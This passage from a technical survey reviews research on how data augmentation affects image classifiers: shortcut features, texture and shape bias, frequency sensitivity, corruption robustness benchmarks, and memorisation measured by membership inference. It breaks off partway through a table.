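Shen and colleagues also tested the idea on CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs. They added a row of random pixel values to one colour channel, in the upper half of cat pictures (for example, row 9 of 32) and the lower half of dog pictures (for example, row 22). They varied the share of training images with the row and left it out of all test images.

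They then compared three ways of training a small ResNet. The first used only the central 28-by-28 pixels of each image, with no augmentation. The second used random 28-by-28 crops. The third matched the first except that it moved the added row by up to two pixels on each pass.

Moving only the row raised test accuracy, even though its position still identified the class in every image that contained it. Random crops could raise accuracy further, since they also shift the animals. When the two rows started next to each other, at 15 and 16, shifting them made their positions overlap between the classes. Accuracy with augmentation then stayed about the same for almost any share of images with the row.

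This is good evidence that weakening a shortcut is enough to help, because the network got no new information about cats or dogs. The smoothing view can also explain the result, since the variance penalty derived by Dao and colleagues would discourage the network from depending on the row's exact position. However, moving the shortcut with random crops and flips was not enough in Wu and colleagues' one-pixel experiments, where every training image contained the shortcut.

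A second CIFAR-10 experiment compared augmented images with new photographs. The training set always contained 50,000 images, which stayed fixed throughout training. A set with 30,000 original photographs, for example, also contained 20,000 altered copies of some of them. When at least half of the images were originals, an altered copy was almost as useful for training as a new photograph.

Shen and colleagues argue that one extra copy of each photograph is too little to teach a network an invariance. They think the copy helps by showing features in slightly different places, so that a cat's ear moved two pixels is nearly as useful as a new one. The result agrees with the exchange rate that Geiping and colleagues measured for fixed crops, but it isn't evidence for the feature view over the symmetry view, because averaging over copies reduces variance whether or not the network becomes invariant.

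Their third experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that augmentation simply supplies more data. Each input was a strip of 15 pixels, with the label's feature in one pixel and noise in the rest. The researchers started with a training set in which the feature appeared equally often at every position, then added correctly labelled examples with the feature always at the third pixel. Unless the noise was very strong, test accuracy stayed the same or fell. Adding more examples with the feature in one position could therefore reduce accuracy, even in a convolutional network, where position should matter little.

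### Augmentation as a simulated intervention

Causal reasoning gives a way to decide which features an augmentation should change. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, trace spurious correlations to a hidden common cause. For example, cows and green pasture could be correlated in photographs because both depend on the country, although neither causes the other. A picture taken in Switzerland is more likely than most to show a cow and also more likely to show green pasture.

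An intervention would break the link. Someone could take cows to the desert, or spread sand over a pasture, and photograph them there. This is rarely practical, so Ilse and colleagues propose to imitate the intervention by altering photographs that already exist. Write photo(b, a) for the image produced by background features b and animal features a. The augmentation has to satisfy

aug(photo(b, a)) = photo(b′, a)

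where b′ is a random value unrelated to the label. Altering the finished photograph must give the same result as altering the background before taking it. If the augmentation does this for every spurious feature, none of them predicts the label in the augmented data.

This requires more than a correct label, as does the exact invariance that Chen and colleagues assume. For example, random rotation greatly reduced accuracy on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Ilse and colleagues suggest that this happens because networks use the usual upright orientation of animals and people, which belongs to a rather than b.

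They choose augmentations using training data from several sources, which they call domains. For each candidate augmentation, they train a network to identify an image's domain, and they keep the augmentations that make this hardest. The table shows average accuracy on a domain left out of training.

| Dataset | Selected augmentations | Without them | With them | With every candidate at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
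| Digits rotated by a different angle in each domain | Rotation | 85.7% | 95.9% | 70.5% |
| Coloured digits | Hue changes and shifts | 17.1% | 74.1% | 65.4% |
| PACS | Brightness, contrast, saturation and hue | 67.1% | 74.9% | 58.8% |

Some labels in the coloured digits are deliberately wrong, so even a model that recognised shapes perfectly would score only 75% on them. Applying every candidate augmentation at once did worse than no augmentation on two of the three datasets, presumably because some combinations also destroy the core features.

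The digit results are less impressive than they look because the candidate augmentations included the operations that distinguish the domains. PACS is a fairer test, and most of the gain there came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 54.1% to 72.2%. The selection method scores augmentations only by how well they hide the domain, so an operation that also erased the animals would score highly.

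A developer can't be sure of having altered every spurious feature. Changing the colours at random breaks the link between cows and green, but a network can still recognise grass by its texture unless the developer replaces the whole background. Ilse and colleagues tested this in a simulation with five spurious and five core features. A model trained with strong noise added to all five spurious features had the same error as one that used only the core features. Adding noise to at least three spurious features still gave a lower error than ordinary training, even when the noise also covered some of the core features.

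### Texture and shape

The best-known evidence that augmentation changes which features a network uses comes from images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed 1,280 such images to people and to convolutional networks (CNNs). Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape, called the shape bias, was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for a ResNet-50.

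They then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the shapes and replaced the textures. In the terms of Ilse and colleagues, this is an intervention on texture. To check that the repainting had worked, they used a network that processes only 9-by-9-pixel pieces of an image. Its top five predictions included the correct label for 70.0% of ordinary photographs but only 10.0% of repainted ones. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%.

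Training on both ordinary and repainted images reduced the error score on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3 and improved results on 13 of the benchmark's 15 kinds of corruption. A network trained only on repainted images was more vulnerable to blur, perhaps because paintings contain a lot of fine detail and the network came to depend on sharp edges.

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) found that ordinary augmentations, which are less extreme than repainting, also affect shape bias. A ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 19.5% with the usual random crops and 28.4% with central crops, probably because random crops often cut off part of an object's outline but leave plenty of its texture. When added to random crops one at a time, blur raised the shape bias to 25.2%, colour changes to 25.8% and pixel noise to 30.7%. Cutout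 and right-angle rotations made little difference.

The effects added up when the researchers combined augmentations. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour changes | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Pixel noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
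| No crops smaller than 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Each augmentation on 75% of images instead of 50% | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Three times as many passes | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Shape bias poorly predicts how well these networks recognise sketches. Colour changes produced 5.7 of the 8.1 points of accuracy gained on sketches but raised the shape bias only slightly. The last three changes raised the shape bias by 26 points and accuracy on sketches by less than one point.

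Other researchers have also questioned whether a preference for shape makes networks more robust. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) reports that pretraining on images of edges increased shape bias but did not consistently improve performance on corrupted images. Repainting increased shape bias and improved performance, so the paper suggests that repainting helps because it adds variety to the training images, and that the shape bias is largely a by-product. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) cites another augmentation that increased shape bias but not robustness to corruption.

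Networks may also learn more about shape than they use. Hermann and colleagues froze the internal features of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, then trained a simple classifier on those features to identify the shape in the mixed images. The classifier was right 66.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for random guessing, although the network itself usually classified the images by texture. So augmentation can change a network's decisions partly by changing how the last layers use features that the earlier layers already compute.

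The mixed-image test has its own problems. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the borrowed texture fills the background as well as the object and often includes colours and pieces of outline. The people tested also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to judge by shape. Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one feature at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept.

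A normally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture. It kept only 28% when the researchers cut the images into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys small shapes such as ears and wheels. People kept 76% after the same shuffling. The researchers conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape. But the comparison is biased towards that conclusion, because by the paper's own measures the filter left about half of the texture, while the shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape.

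Comparisons between networks are safer because each was tested on the same images. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy after shuffling, more than twice the share kept by the ordinary ResNet-50. The modern recipe combines stronger augmentation with other regularisation and longer training, so augmentation may explain only part of the difference.

### Sensitivity frequency by frequency

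Texture and shape are hard to define precisely, whereas spatial frequency is easy to measure. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested networks on one frequency at a time:

1. Make a pattern of waves with a single frequency and direction, scaled to a fixed overall strength.
2. Add it to the test images, with a random sign in each colour channel.
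3. Record the network's error rate.
4. Repeat this for every frequency and direction, and plot the error rates on a grid with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

The result is a Fourier heat map. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with only flips and crops made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adding random pixel noise during training made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. Adversarial training had a similar effect.

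The ridge regression result from the smoothing view suggests why. Pixel noise is equally strong at every frequency, while most of the variation in photographs is at low frequencies. High frequencies therefore lose most of their weight, as the weak feature did in the earlier comparison of noise with masking. Here the smoothing view and the feature view describe the same effect.

The change improved accuracy on some corruptions and reduced it on others. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on selected corruptions, with the corruption results averaged over five levels of severity.

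| Test images | Flips and crops | With pixel noise | With AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96% | 94% | 97% |
| Shot noise (grain, as in dim light) | 68% | 92% | 78% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 76% |
| Gaussian blur | 73% | 79% | 88% |
| Motion blur | 81% | 77% | 85% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 95% |
| Reduced contrast | 82% | 57% | 95% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77% | 83% | 86% |

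Fog and reduced contrast mostly alter low frequencies, which the network trained with noise had come to depend on. Blur mostly alters high frequencies, and the results for blur were mixed.

Yin and colleagues then tried the reverse, training a network with random noise that had the same strength as fog at each frequency. The heat map showed that the network had become less sensitive to low frequencies, yet its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because photographs contain so much of their information at low frequencies. A network's sensitivity to single waves therefore did not predict its accuracy on fog.

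AutoAugment, a mixture of operations that a search procedure selected for accuracy on ordinary images, did better overall than pixel noise. It improved accuracy on all but one of the corruptions, even after the researchers removed its brightness and contrast operations to keep the test fair. They see this as a reason to train on varied augmentations, since no single one helped against every corruption.

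A later method, described in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023), is faster than testing each wave separately. It uses a Fourier transform to express the input gradient by frequency instead of by pixel. The gradient measures the response to very small changes, whereas the waves in a heat map can be strong. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its training method, its architecture and the dataset.

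In *DFM-X*, Wang, Brune and colleagues (2023) use image frequencies to design an augmentation meant to prevent shortcuts. They first remove frequencies one at a time to find those a trained network depends on for each class. They then filter images of other classes to keep only these frequencies, and train a new network on the filtered images with their correct labels. For example, if the first network relied on certain frequencies to recognise frogs, the new network would also train on pictures of trucks containing only those frequencies.

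Filtering half of the training images this way raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 77.5% to 81.4%, with almost no change on ordinary images. AugMix, a general-purpose augmentation that doesn't target shortcuts, did better, reaching 83.5%, and combining the two methods reached 84.6%. Better accuracy on corrupted images is only indirect evidence that a network relies less on shortcuts.

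### Paths through the space of representations

Heat maps and mixed images each test for a feature that researchers chose in advance. A study by He and colleagues instead compared entire representations, which are a network's internal responses to a set of unaltered test images. They treated each representation as a cloud of points, with one point per image. Two networks can contain the same information in differently oriented clouds, so the researchers first shifted, rescaled, rotated or reflected one cloud to match the other as closely as possible. They then measured the distance between the networks as the remaining mismatch, expressed as an angle.

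The representations followed smooth, orderly paths as an augmentation became stronger, but this order disappeared without the alignment step. A linear model could use a network's responses to unaltered images alone to predict how much noise the network had trained with, even for networks not used to fit the model. Weak augmentation changed the representations about as much as retraining from a different random initialisation, and only stronger augmentation had a clearly larger effect.

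The paths of eight augmentations, including rotation, noise and cutout, mostly diverged by about 60 to 81 degrees. Two random directions in a space of about a million dimensions would almost certainly be close to 90 degrees apart, so the effects of the augmentations probably overlap to some extent. Averaging the predictions of two networks, each trained with a different augmentation, improved accuracy more when the angle between their paths was larger.

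These results support the claim that different augmentations change what a network computes in different ways, at least for image classifiers trained mostly on CIFAR-10. They don't show whether any of the changes reduced the use of shortcuts. He and colleagues did not include spurious features in their tests, and the distance between two representations isn't enough to identify which features caused it. Two augmentations could change a network's representation by the same distance even if one made it rely more on the shapes of animals and the other on their backgrounds. A network could also stop using a shortcut while its representation stayed the same by this measure. For example, the ResNet-50 of Hermann and colleagues contained information about shape that it seldom used, so retraining only its final layer could change its decisions without changing its internal responses.

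## The view that augmentation protects only against changes it resembles

Sceptics doubt that augmentation protects a network against changes very different from those used in training. They attribute any robustness it provides to the developer's decisions about what should not determine the label. A developer who replaces the textures in a set of photographs, for example, has already decided that texture should not. The sceptics' argument starts from what can be learned from training data, and most of their evidence comes from artificially damaged images.

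### Two stories that fit the same photographs

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that one cannot tell from training data alone which features will keep predicting the label in new places. Their example uses the shapes and colours of digits, but the same problem can arise with photographs of animals. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of photographs from two countries, and each shows an animal shaped like a cow or a camel, standing on grass or sand. Half the photographs are labelled A and half B, with no record of what the letters mean. Label A usually goes with cow shapes and grass, and label B usually goes with camel shapes and sand.

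| | What the label records | Shape matches the label | Background matches the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story 1 | The animal | 90% in both countries | 85% in one country, 95% in the other |
| Story 2 | The land | 85% in one country, 95% in the other | 90% in both countries |

If mismatches in shape and background occur independently within each country, both features match the label in story 1 in 0.9 × 0.85 = 76.5% of photographs from one country and 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% from the other, or 81% overall. The overall figure is also 81% in story 2. In both stories, only the shape matches in 9% of photographs, only the background in another 9%, and neither in 1%. The pooled data therefore look the same in both stories, and collecting more photographs would not help to tell them apart.

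The difference matters in a third country, where most cows stand on sand. A model that relies on the background will fail there if the label records the animal, and a model that relies on shape will fail if the label records the land. No training method that receives only the pooled photographs and labels can be right in both cases.

Lin, Tan and colleagues showed this with two sets of coloured digits whose training data had the same statistics. Shape was the stable feature in one set, which followed the design of the gradient starvation experiments, and colour was the stable feature in the other. In the test data, the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time. Ordinary training relied on colour and scored 14.5% when shape was stable and 80.1% when colour was. A method that tried to infer the hidden sources of the data did the opposite, scoring 67.2% and 17.8%. Only the method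 from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, which looks for features whose link to the label is the same in every source, did well on both, with 66.4% and 84.7%. It succeeded because the researchers supplied the source of each digit.

Augmentation is another way to supply the missing information. A developer who replaces the backgrounds at random assumes that story 1 is true. If story 2 is true, the same augmentation destroys the core feature. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) likewise treats edits that preserve the label as knowledge from outside the training data.

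The proof is sound, but it supports only part of the sceptical view. The outside knowledge can also come from the network's architecture or from a record of where each photograph was taken. The proof also leaves open whether an augmentation can protect against changes it does not resemble. Training on blurred images might help a network cope with snow, for example, but only experiments can show whether it does.

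### From one kind of noise to another

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50 networks, each on a single kind of distortion, to sort photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. People did the same task after seeing each image for a fifth of a second. Each network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on.

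The networks did much worse on other distortions. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look similar to people, but networks trained on either one scored close to chance on the other. Training on eight distortions at once hardly helped. When the researchers left one of the two kinds of noise out of training, accuracy on it was 11% to 14%, compared with over 70% for a network trained on that noise and about 6% for guessing.

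The failure depends partly on how strong the training noise is. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, point out that the earlier study used much stronger noise than theirs. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with moderate noise added to half of the images. Its accuracy on the blur, weather and digital corruptions in ImageNet-C rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, although it had trained on none of them. So protection can extend beyond the kind of change used in training, although pixel noise made the CIFAR-10 networks of Yin and colleagues worse on fog.

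### Measuring resemblance

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested whether resemblance predicts which corruptions an augmentation helps with. They first found that training on blends of shifted or rotated copies of an image improved accuracy on motion-blurred images, although blur was not among the operations. Several slightly shifted copies laid over one another look much like a blurred photograph. Colour changes gave no gain on blurred images.

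To measure resemblance in general, they compared how transformations change a network's internal responses:

1. Train a network with only the standard crops and flips, and use its last hidden layer to turn each image x into a list of features φ(x).
2. Apply a transformation t to 100 images and average the change in their features. This gives f(t) = average of [φ(t(x)) − φ(x)].
3. Do this for 100 random versions of a corruption, and average the results to find the corruption's centre.
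4. Draw 100,000 random transformations from the augmentation, and find the distance from the centre to the nearest one.

The last step measures the distance from the corruption's centre to the nearest transformation instead of the average one. In an example with two features, the corruption's centre is (3, 4) and the augmentation produces the changes (0, 0), (3, 3) and (−6, 0). The nearest change, (3, 3), is 1 away, while the average of the three, (−1, 1), is 5 away, so comparing averages would make the augmentation seem irrelevant.

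Mintun and colleagues justified this choice by training on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values. Error on impulse noise stayed low unless the mixture contained almost none of it. They suggest that networks can memorise rare examples, so an occasional similar image is enough to keep error low.

They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with all 512 combinations of nine simple operations. For 12 of the 15 standard corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, where 1 would mean that ranking the combinations by distance or by error gave the same order. It reached 0.90 for impulse noise but was only 0.27 for brightness and 0.33 for JPEG compression. Resemblance therefore predicts error well for most corruptions, but not for all.

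### AugMix and the corruptions left out of training

Networks can also get better at handling corruptions that researchers deliberately kept out of training. The best-known example is *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019), which applies three random chains of one to three operations to an image, blends the results in random proportions, and then blends in the original. An extra term in the loss penalises the network for giving different predictions for the original and two such blends. *AugMix* used no noise or blur, and left out operations that overlapped with the test corruptions, such as contrast and brightness changes.

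Results on ImageNet-C are usually reported as mean corruption error, the average of a network's errors on 15 corruptions, each taken as a percentage of AlexNet's. AugMix reduced this score from 80.6 to 68.4 for a ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10-C, the equivalent benchmark for small images, it reduced a network's unscaled error rate from 26.9% to 11.2%. Random chains of operations alone reduced it to 17.0%, so variety accounted for most of the gain.

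Leaving the exact test corruptions out of training is a weak safeguard if the blended images look like them. Rusak and colleagues note that posterising, an AugMix operation that reduces the number of colour levels, produces images similar to heavily compressed JPEGs. Mintun and colleagues ranked AugMix's transformations by their distance from the test corruptions. Training on only about 100 of the nearest transformations gave slightly better accuracy than training on the full range, while training on the most distant ones lowered accuracy by about five points. This is better evidence than the correlations because the researchers varied the resemblance while keeping the method the same.

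### Corruptions chosen to be dissimilar

For a harder test, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C, including sparkles, checkerboards and ripples like those light makes through water. They adjusted the strengths so that ordinarily trained networks had similar error rates on both sets, 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on the new one. The table shows how much each augmentation reduced those error rates.

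| Augmentation | Reduction on ImageNet-C | Reduction on the new corruptions | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch Gaussian (noise in a random square) | 8.8 points | 1.1 points | 13% |
| Repainted images | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Adversarial noise | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix together | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |

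For adversarial noise, Rusak and colleagues trained a second network to find noise that misleads the classifier. DeepAugment passes each image through an image-processing network while disturbing that network's internal workings. The figures for these two methods allow only a rougher comparison because they come from networks with different training settings.

Every augmentation lost part of its advantage on the new corruptions. Five models whose robustness came mainly from other sources, such as more data or a different architecture, showed no such pattern, and three of them did better on the new set, so greater difficulty alone does not explain the loss.

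The surviving gains also depended heavily on which corruptions were in the set. Without the checkerboards and one kind of noise, the baseline error was 57.4%. AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian did barely better, at 57.3% and 57.2%, while AugMix was still about three points better, at 54.3%. The excluded noise resembles impulse noise, although the distance measure placed the two far apart, so some of the original gains may have come from a resemblance that the measure did not capture.

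AugMix and DeepAugment kept more than half of their gains, so diverse mixtures are still partial evidence against the view. The evidence from noise is weaker, especially for Patch Gaussian. Mintun and colleagues also explain AugMix's success by resemblance, since a more varied mixture is more likely to include something close to a new corruption. The gains from repainted images are harder to explain this way, because these images look unlike any corruption in ImageNet-C but still improved accuracy on it.

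### Treating each augmentation as a domain

Piratla and Shankar (2020), in *Untapped Potential of Data Augmentation*, argue that standard training wastes much of the potential benefit of augmented images. They propose treating original and altered images as separate domains and using methods that favour features common to both. In networks trained with AugMix, they found that a simple classifier could use the responses two layers before the output to distinguish original from altered images, with 77% to 100% accuracy depending on the network. One layer later, its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

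The networks also lost accuracy on distortions they had trained on. A CIFAR-100 network scored 71.2% on ordinary images, 69.9% on AugMix blends and 65.4% on the same distortions without the original image blended in. Some of this loss may occur because the distortions remove information. The classifier result is also weak evidence of harm, because a network can contain information it does not use in its decisions.

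The proposal is largely untested. When Piratla and Shankar removed the part of the final layer that was specific to one kind of image, performance on corrupted images got worse. They suggest removing it during training instead, but did not try this. Mintun's benchmark therefore does not yet support this reply.

### Corruption benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Scores have risen a lot since these studies. The 2019 figures in the table are for the same networks with and without AugMix, while the recent results come from different networks.

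| Benchmark | Ordinary training, 2019 | AugMix, 2019 | Recent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, accuracy | 73.1% | 88.8% | 93.54% |
| CIFAR-100-C, accuracy | 46.7% | 64.1% | 74.9% |
| ImageNet-C, mean corruption error (lower is better) | 80.6 | 68.4 | 19.6 |

Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) reported the recent CIFAR results in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*. They added computer-generated images to the training set, repainted some of them, and applied simple random operations. Repainting made the generated images less like real photographs by a standard measure of image quality, yet networks trained on them did better. Closeness to the original photographs is evidently a poor guide to which training images will help.

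The ImageNet-C score comes from *DINOv3* (2025), whose largest model has seven billion parameters and was trained on a huge set of unlabelled images. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) cites evidence that such large-scale pretraining improves robustness, whereas training on particular corruptions fails on unseen corruptions. Augmentation is still one of the main approaches, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026).

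Models that answer questions about images also differ in robustness. On one set of questions in *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), Qwen3-VL-30B made 56% to 71% as many errors as a reference model, Gemma-3-12B, depending on the category of corruption. On a harder set, all the models tested were much closer to that set's reference model.

High scores on the old corruptions no longer show that a model can handle unfamiliar images. Blur, noise and compression are common on the web, and *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) suggests that this is why such models cope with them fairly well. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore designed six distortions that are rare even online, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. They compared 58 image classifiers, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 19 people on these distortions.

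The best models matched or beat the best people overall, although people did better on the strongest version of a distortion that redraws the image as bent vertical lines. In 2018, people were more robust than standard networks to nearly every distortion tested. The new result counts against the strictest form of the sceptical view because the models had probably never seen these distortions.

Training on the exact distortions still raised one large model's average accuracy across the six from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell only slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%. Li, Klein and colleagues ran this experiment to check that the distorted images were still recognisable, and they warn that the model probably learned cues specific to the distortions.

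### Predictions for real-world shifts

Mintun and colleagues predict that gains on artificial corruptions will carry over to natural ones that look similar, but probably not to others. They suggest this could explain why two earlier studies, which used different artificial and natural images, disagreed about whether such gains carry over.

If this view is correct, training with noise and blur should help the wildlife cameras of Beery and colleagues on dark nights or when a lens is dirty, but do little at a new location where the animals stand in front of different plants. The distance measure covers only low-level changes to an image, so it cannot directly test the prediction about new locations. But if the sceptics are right, pasting the animals onto new backgrounds should help more at new locations than AugMix does, even if AugMix scores higher on every corruption benchmark.

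## Does augmentation reduce memorisation?

Augmentation can lower an example's memorisation score by helping networks that did not train on the example recognise it, or by making networks that did train on it fail to. Neither effect is certain for rare images, which are the hardest to predict from the rest of the training set. A network that stopped memorising them might also become less accurate.

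### Why memorising rare examples can help

In 2020 Vitaly Feldman proposed that a model has to memorise to get close to the best possible accuracy on long-tailed data, in which rare and unusual examples make up a large share. Feldman and Zhang summarise the argument as treating a dataset as a mixture of subpopulations, such as breeds of cattle, a few common and many rare. The subpopulations differ so much that a model cannot be accurate on one without having seen an example of it.

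Suppose that 50 of 1,000 training photographs each show a breed that appears nowhere else in the collection. If the distribution of breeds has a long tail, each of these breeds will make up very roughly a thousandth of future photographs, and all 50 together about 5%. A network that treated the 50 photographs as noise could lose up to five percentage points of accuracy.

A network can't memorise only the useful photographs, because nothing in the training data distinguishes them from the mislabelled ones. A lone photograph of a Highland cow and a lone photograph of a shaggy dog mislabelled "cow" both look unlike the other photographs labelled "cow", so a network that fits the first will also fit the second. Feldman proved that, for typical long-tailed distributions, not memorising greatly increases error on new examples when there are fewer training examples than subpopulations.

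Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on ImageNet. Removing the training images with memorisation scores of at least 0.3 lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points when the same number were removed at random. The difference is modest, but some of the memorised images are mislabelled, which could have made the group less useful than average.

They found more direct evidence in pairs of images where one memorised training image changed the chance of a correct answer on one test image by at least 15 percentage points. There were 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images (2.92% of the test set). Of these test images, 1,298 depended this strongly on only one training image, and in most pairs the two images looked alike. Memorisation mattered much less on MNIST, where handwritten digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples.

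Augmentation could reduce or increase memorisation of these rare images. If a training set has only one photograph of a Highland cow, training on crops of it might help a network learn what the breed looks like, or might only give the network more chances to fit that photograph.

### The average score and the generalisation gap

Averaged over a training set, the memorisation score nearly equals the generalisation gap. The average chance of labelling an example correctly after training on it is the training accuracy. The average chance after training without it is almost the same as the test accuracy, because the example is then unseen and training on one fewer example has only a tiny effect.

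Without augmentation, Li and colleagues' networks reached 100% training accuracy and 54.0% test accuracy on CIFAR-100, so the average memorisation score was about 0.46. With crops and flips, training accuracy was still 100% but test accuracy rose to 70.3%, which lowered the average score to about 0.30. Any augmentation that raises test accuracy while the network still fits every training image must reduce memorisation on average.

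Average memorisation can hide what happens to the most memorised examples, which matter most for privacy. A person with a rare disease is more likely than most to be an unusual example in a medical dataset, and showing that a model was trained on their record could reveal the diagnosis.

### Which training images can someone identify?

Li and colleagues used membership inference to study these examples. For each training method, they trained 128 networks, each on a random half of 60,000 images, so that half of the networks trained on any given image. Their main measure compares a network's confidence on an image with the typical confidence of networks that trained on that image and of networks that did not.

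Simpler measures, based only on confidence, miss many of the most memorised images because a network is often less confident about these unusual images, even after training on them, than about ordinary ones it has never seen. On CIFAR-100, a simple measure was right about 75.6% of the time and the calibrated one about 80.3%. The gap was much wider at a false positive rate of 0.1%, where one in 1,000 images outside the training set is wrongly identified as a training image. At that rate, the simple measure identified 0.08% of the training images and the calibrated one 25.7%.

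The table gives the share of training images identified at a 0.1% false positive rate. Every method below the second row also used crops and flips. Label smoothing makes the training labels less certain, and distillation replaces them with another network's predictions.

| Training method | Generalisation gap, CIFAR-100 | Identified, CIFAR-100 | Identified, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 46.0 points | 54.3% | 20.4% |
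| Crops and flips | 29.7 | 34.2% | 8.2% |
| Colour changes | 29.7 | 34.2% | 8.2% |
| Pixel noise | 30.3 | 33.8% | 8.3% |
| Cutout | 29.7 | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Mixup | 28.5 | 32.7% | 5.2% |
| Label smoothing | 27.8 | 39.2% | 5.2% |
| Distillation | 27.2 | 28.7% | 7.0% |
| Some labels randomised | 28.1 | 19.5% | 5.9% |
| Adversarial training | 48.2 | 68.6% | 23.8% |

Crops and flips reduced the share of training images identified by more than a third on CIFAR-100 and by more than half on CIFAR-10, but many images could still be identified. With about 30,000 training images per network, a share of 34.2% is roughly 10,000 correct identifications, compared with about 30 false ones.

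Most of the other augmentations had little additional effect on memorisation. This is unsurprising for colour changes and pixel noise, because the researchers chose the strengths that gave the best test accuracy, and those were very weak. Randomising some of the labels had a much larger effect on CIFAR-100. It lowered the memorisation scores of many images, especially those with high scores, probably because a network that is sometimes trained on the wrong label for an image fits that image less closely. Test accuracy barely changed, at 69.9% compared with 70.3%.

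The effect of mixup, for example, can depend on the rest of the training recipe. On CIFAR-100, mixup without crops and flips lowered test accuracy from 54.0% to 49.3% and raised the share of images identified from 54.3% to 75.9%. On CIFAR-10, where mixup alone slightly improved test accuracy, the share fell from 20.4% to 16.5%. The pattern was similar on non-image data. Randomly flipping 10% of the yes-or-no entries in a dataset of people's location check-ins raised test accuracy from 61.6% to 65.7% and lowered the share identified from 52.4% to 46.8%, although the results varied a lot between networks. Flipping 1% of the entries in a dataset of shopping histories did not improve accuracy, and the share rose from 19.3% to 22.2%.

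Label smoothing is an exception to this pattern. On CIFAR-100 and a dataset of house numbers, it improved test accuracy but made more training images identifiable. On CIFAR-10, it made fewer identifiable. Membership inference depends on a network's confidence as well as on whether its answers are right, so it can detect differences that the memorisation score does not.

Li and colleagues conclude that the generalisation gap and privacy leakage are much less closely related than earlier work suggested. Across the augmentations on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two was 0.71 with a simple confidence measure and 0.22 with the calibrated one. However, these networks all used crops and flips, and their average gaps ranged only from 6.7 to 7.4 points. Networks trained without augmentation and those with adversarial training had gaps of about 17 points, and far more of their training images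 were identifiable. So the gap is a poor guide to small differences in memorisation between similar recipes, but large changes in the two still tend to occur together.

The architecture also affects memorisation. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (Doan, Gu and Alouani, 2026) found that batch normalisation, a common step that rescales a network's internal responses during training, increases memorisation of mislabelled and unusual images.

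### Why studies disagree about augmentation as a defence

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?*, reached a less favourable conclusion about augmentation. They argued that a network trained on altered copies of images has fitted those copies, so testing only one version of each image will underestimate what the network has retained. They compared such a test with one that uses all the copies. The table gives the share of correct guesses on CIFAR-10, where chance is 50%.

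| Network | No augmentation | Augmentation, one version checked | Augmentation, all copies checked |
|---|---|---|---|
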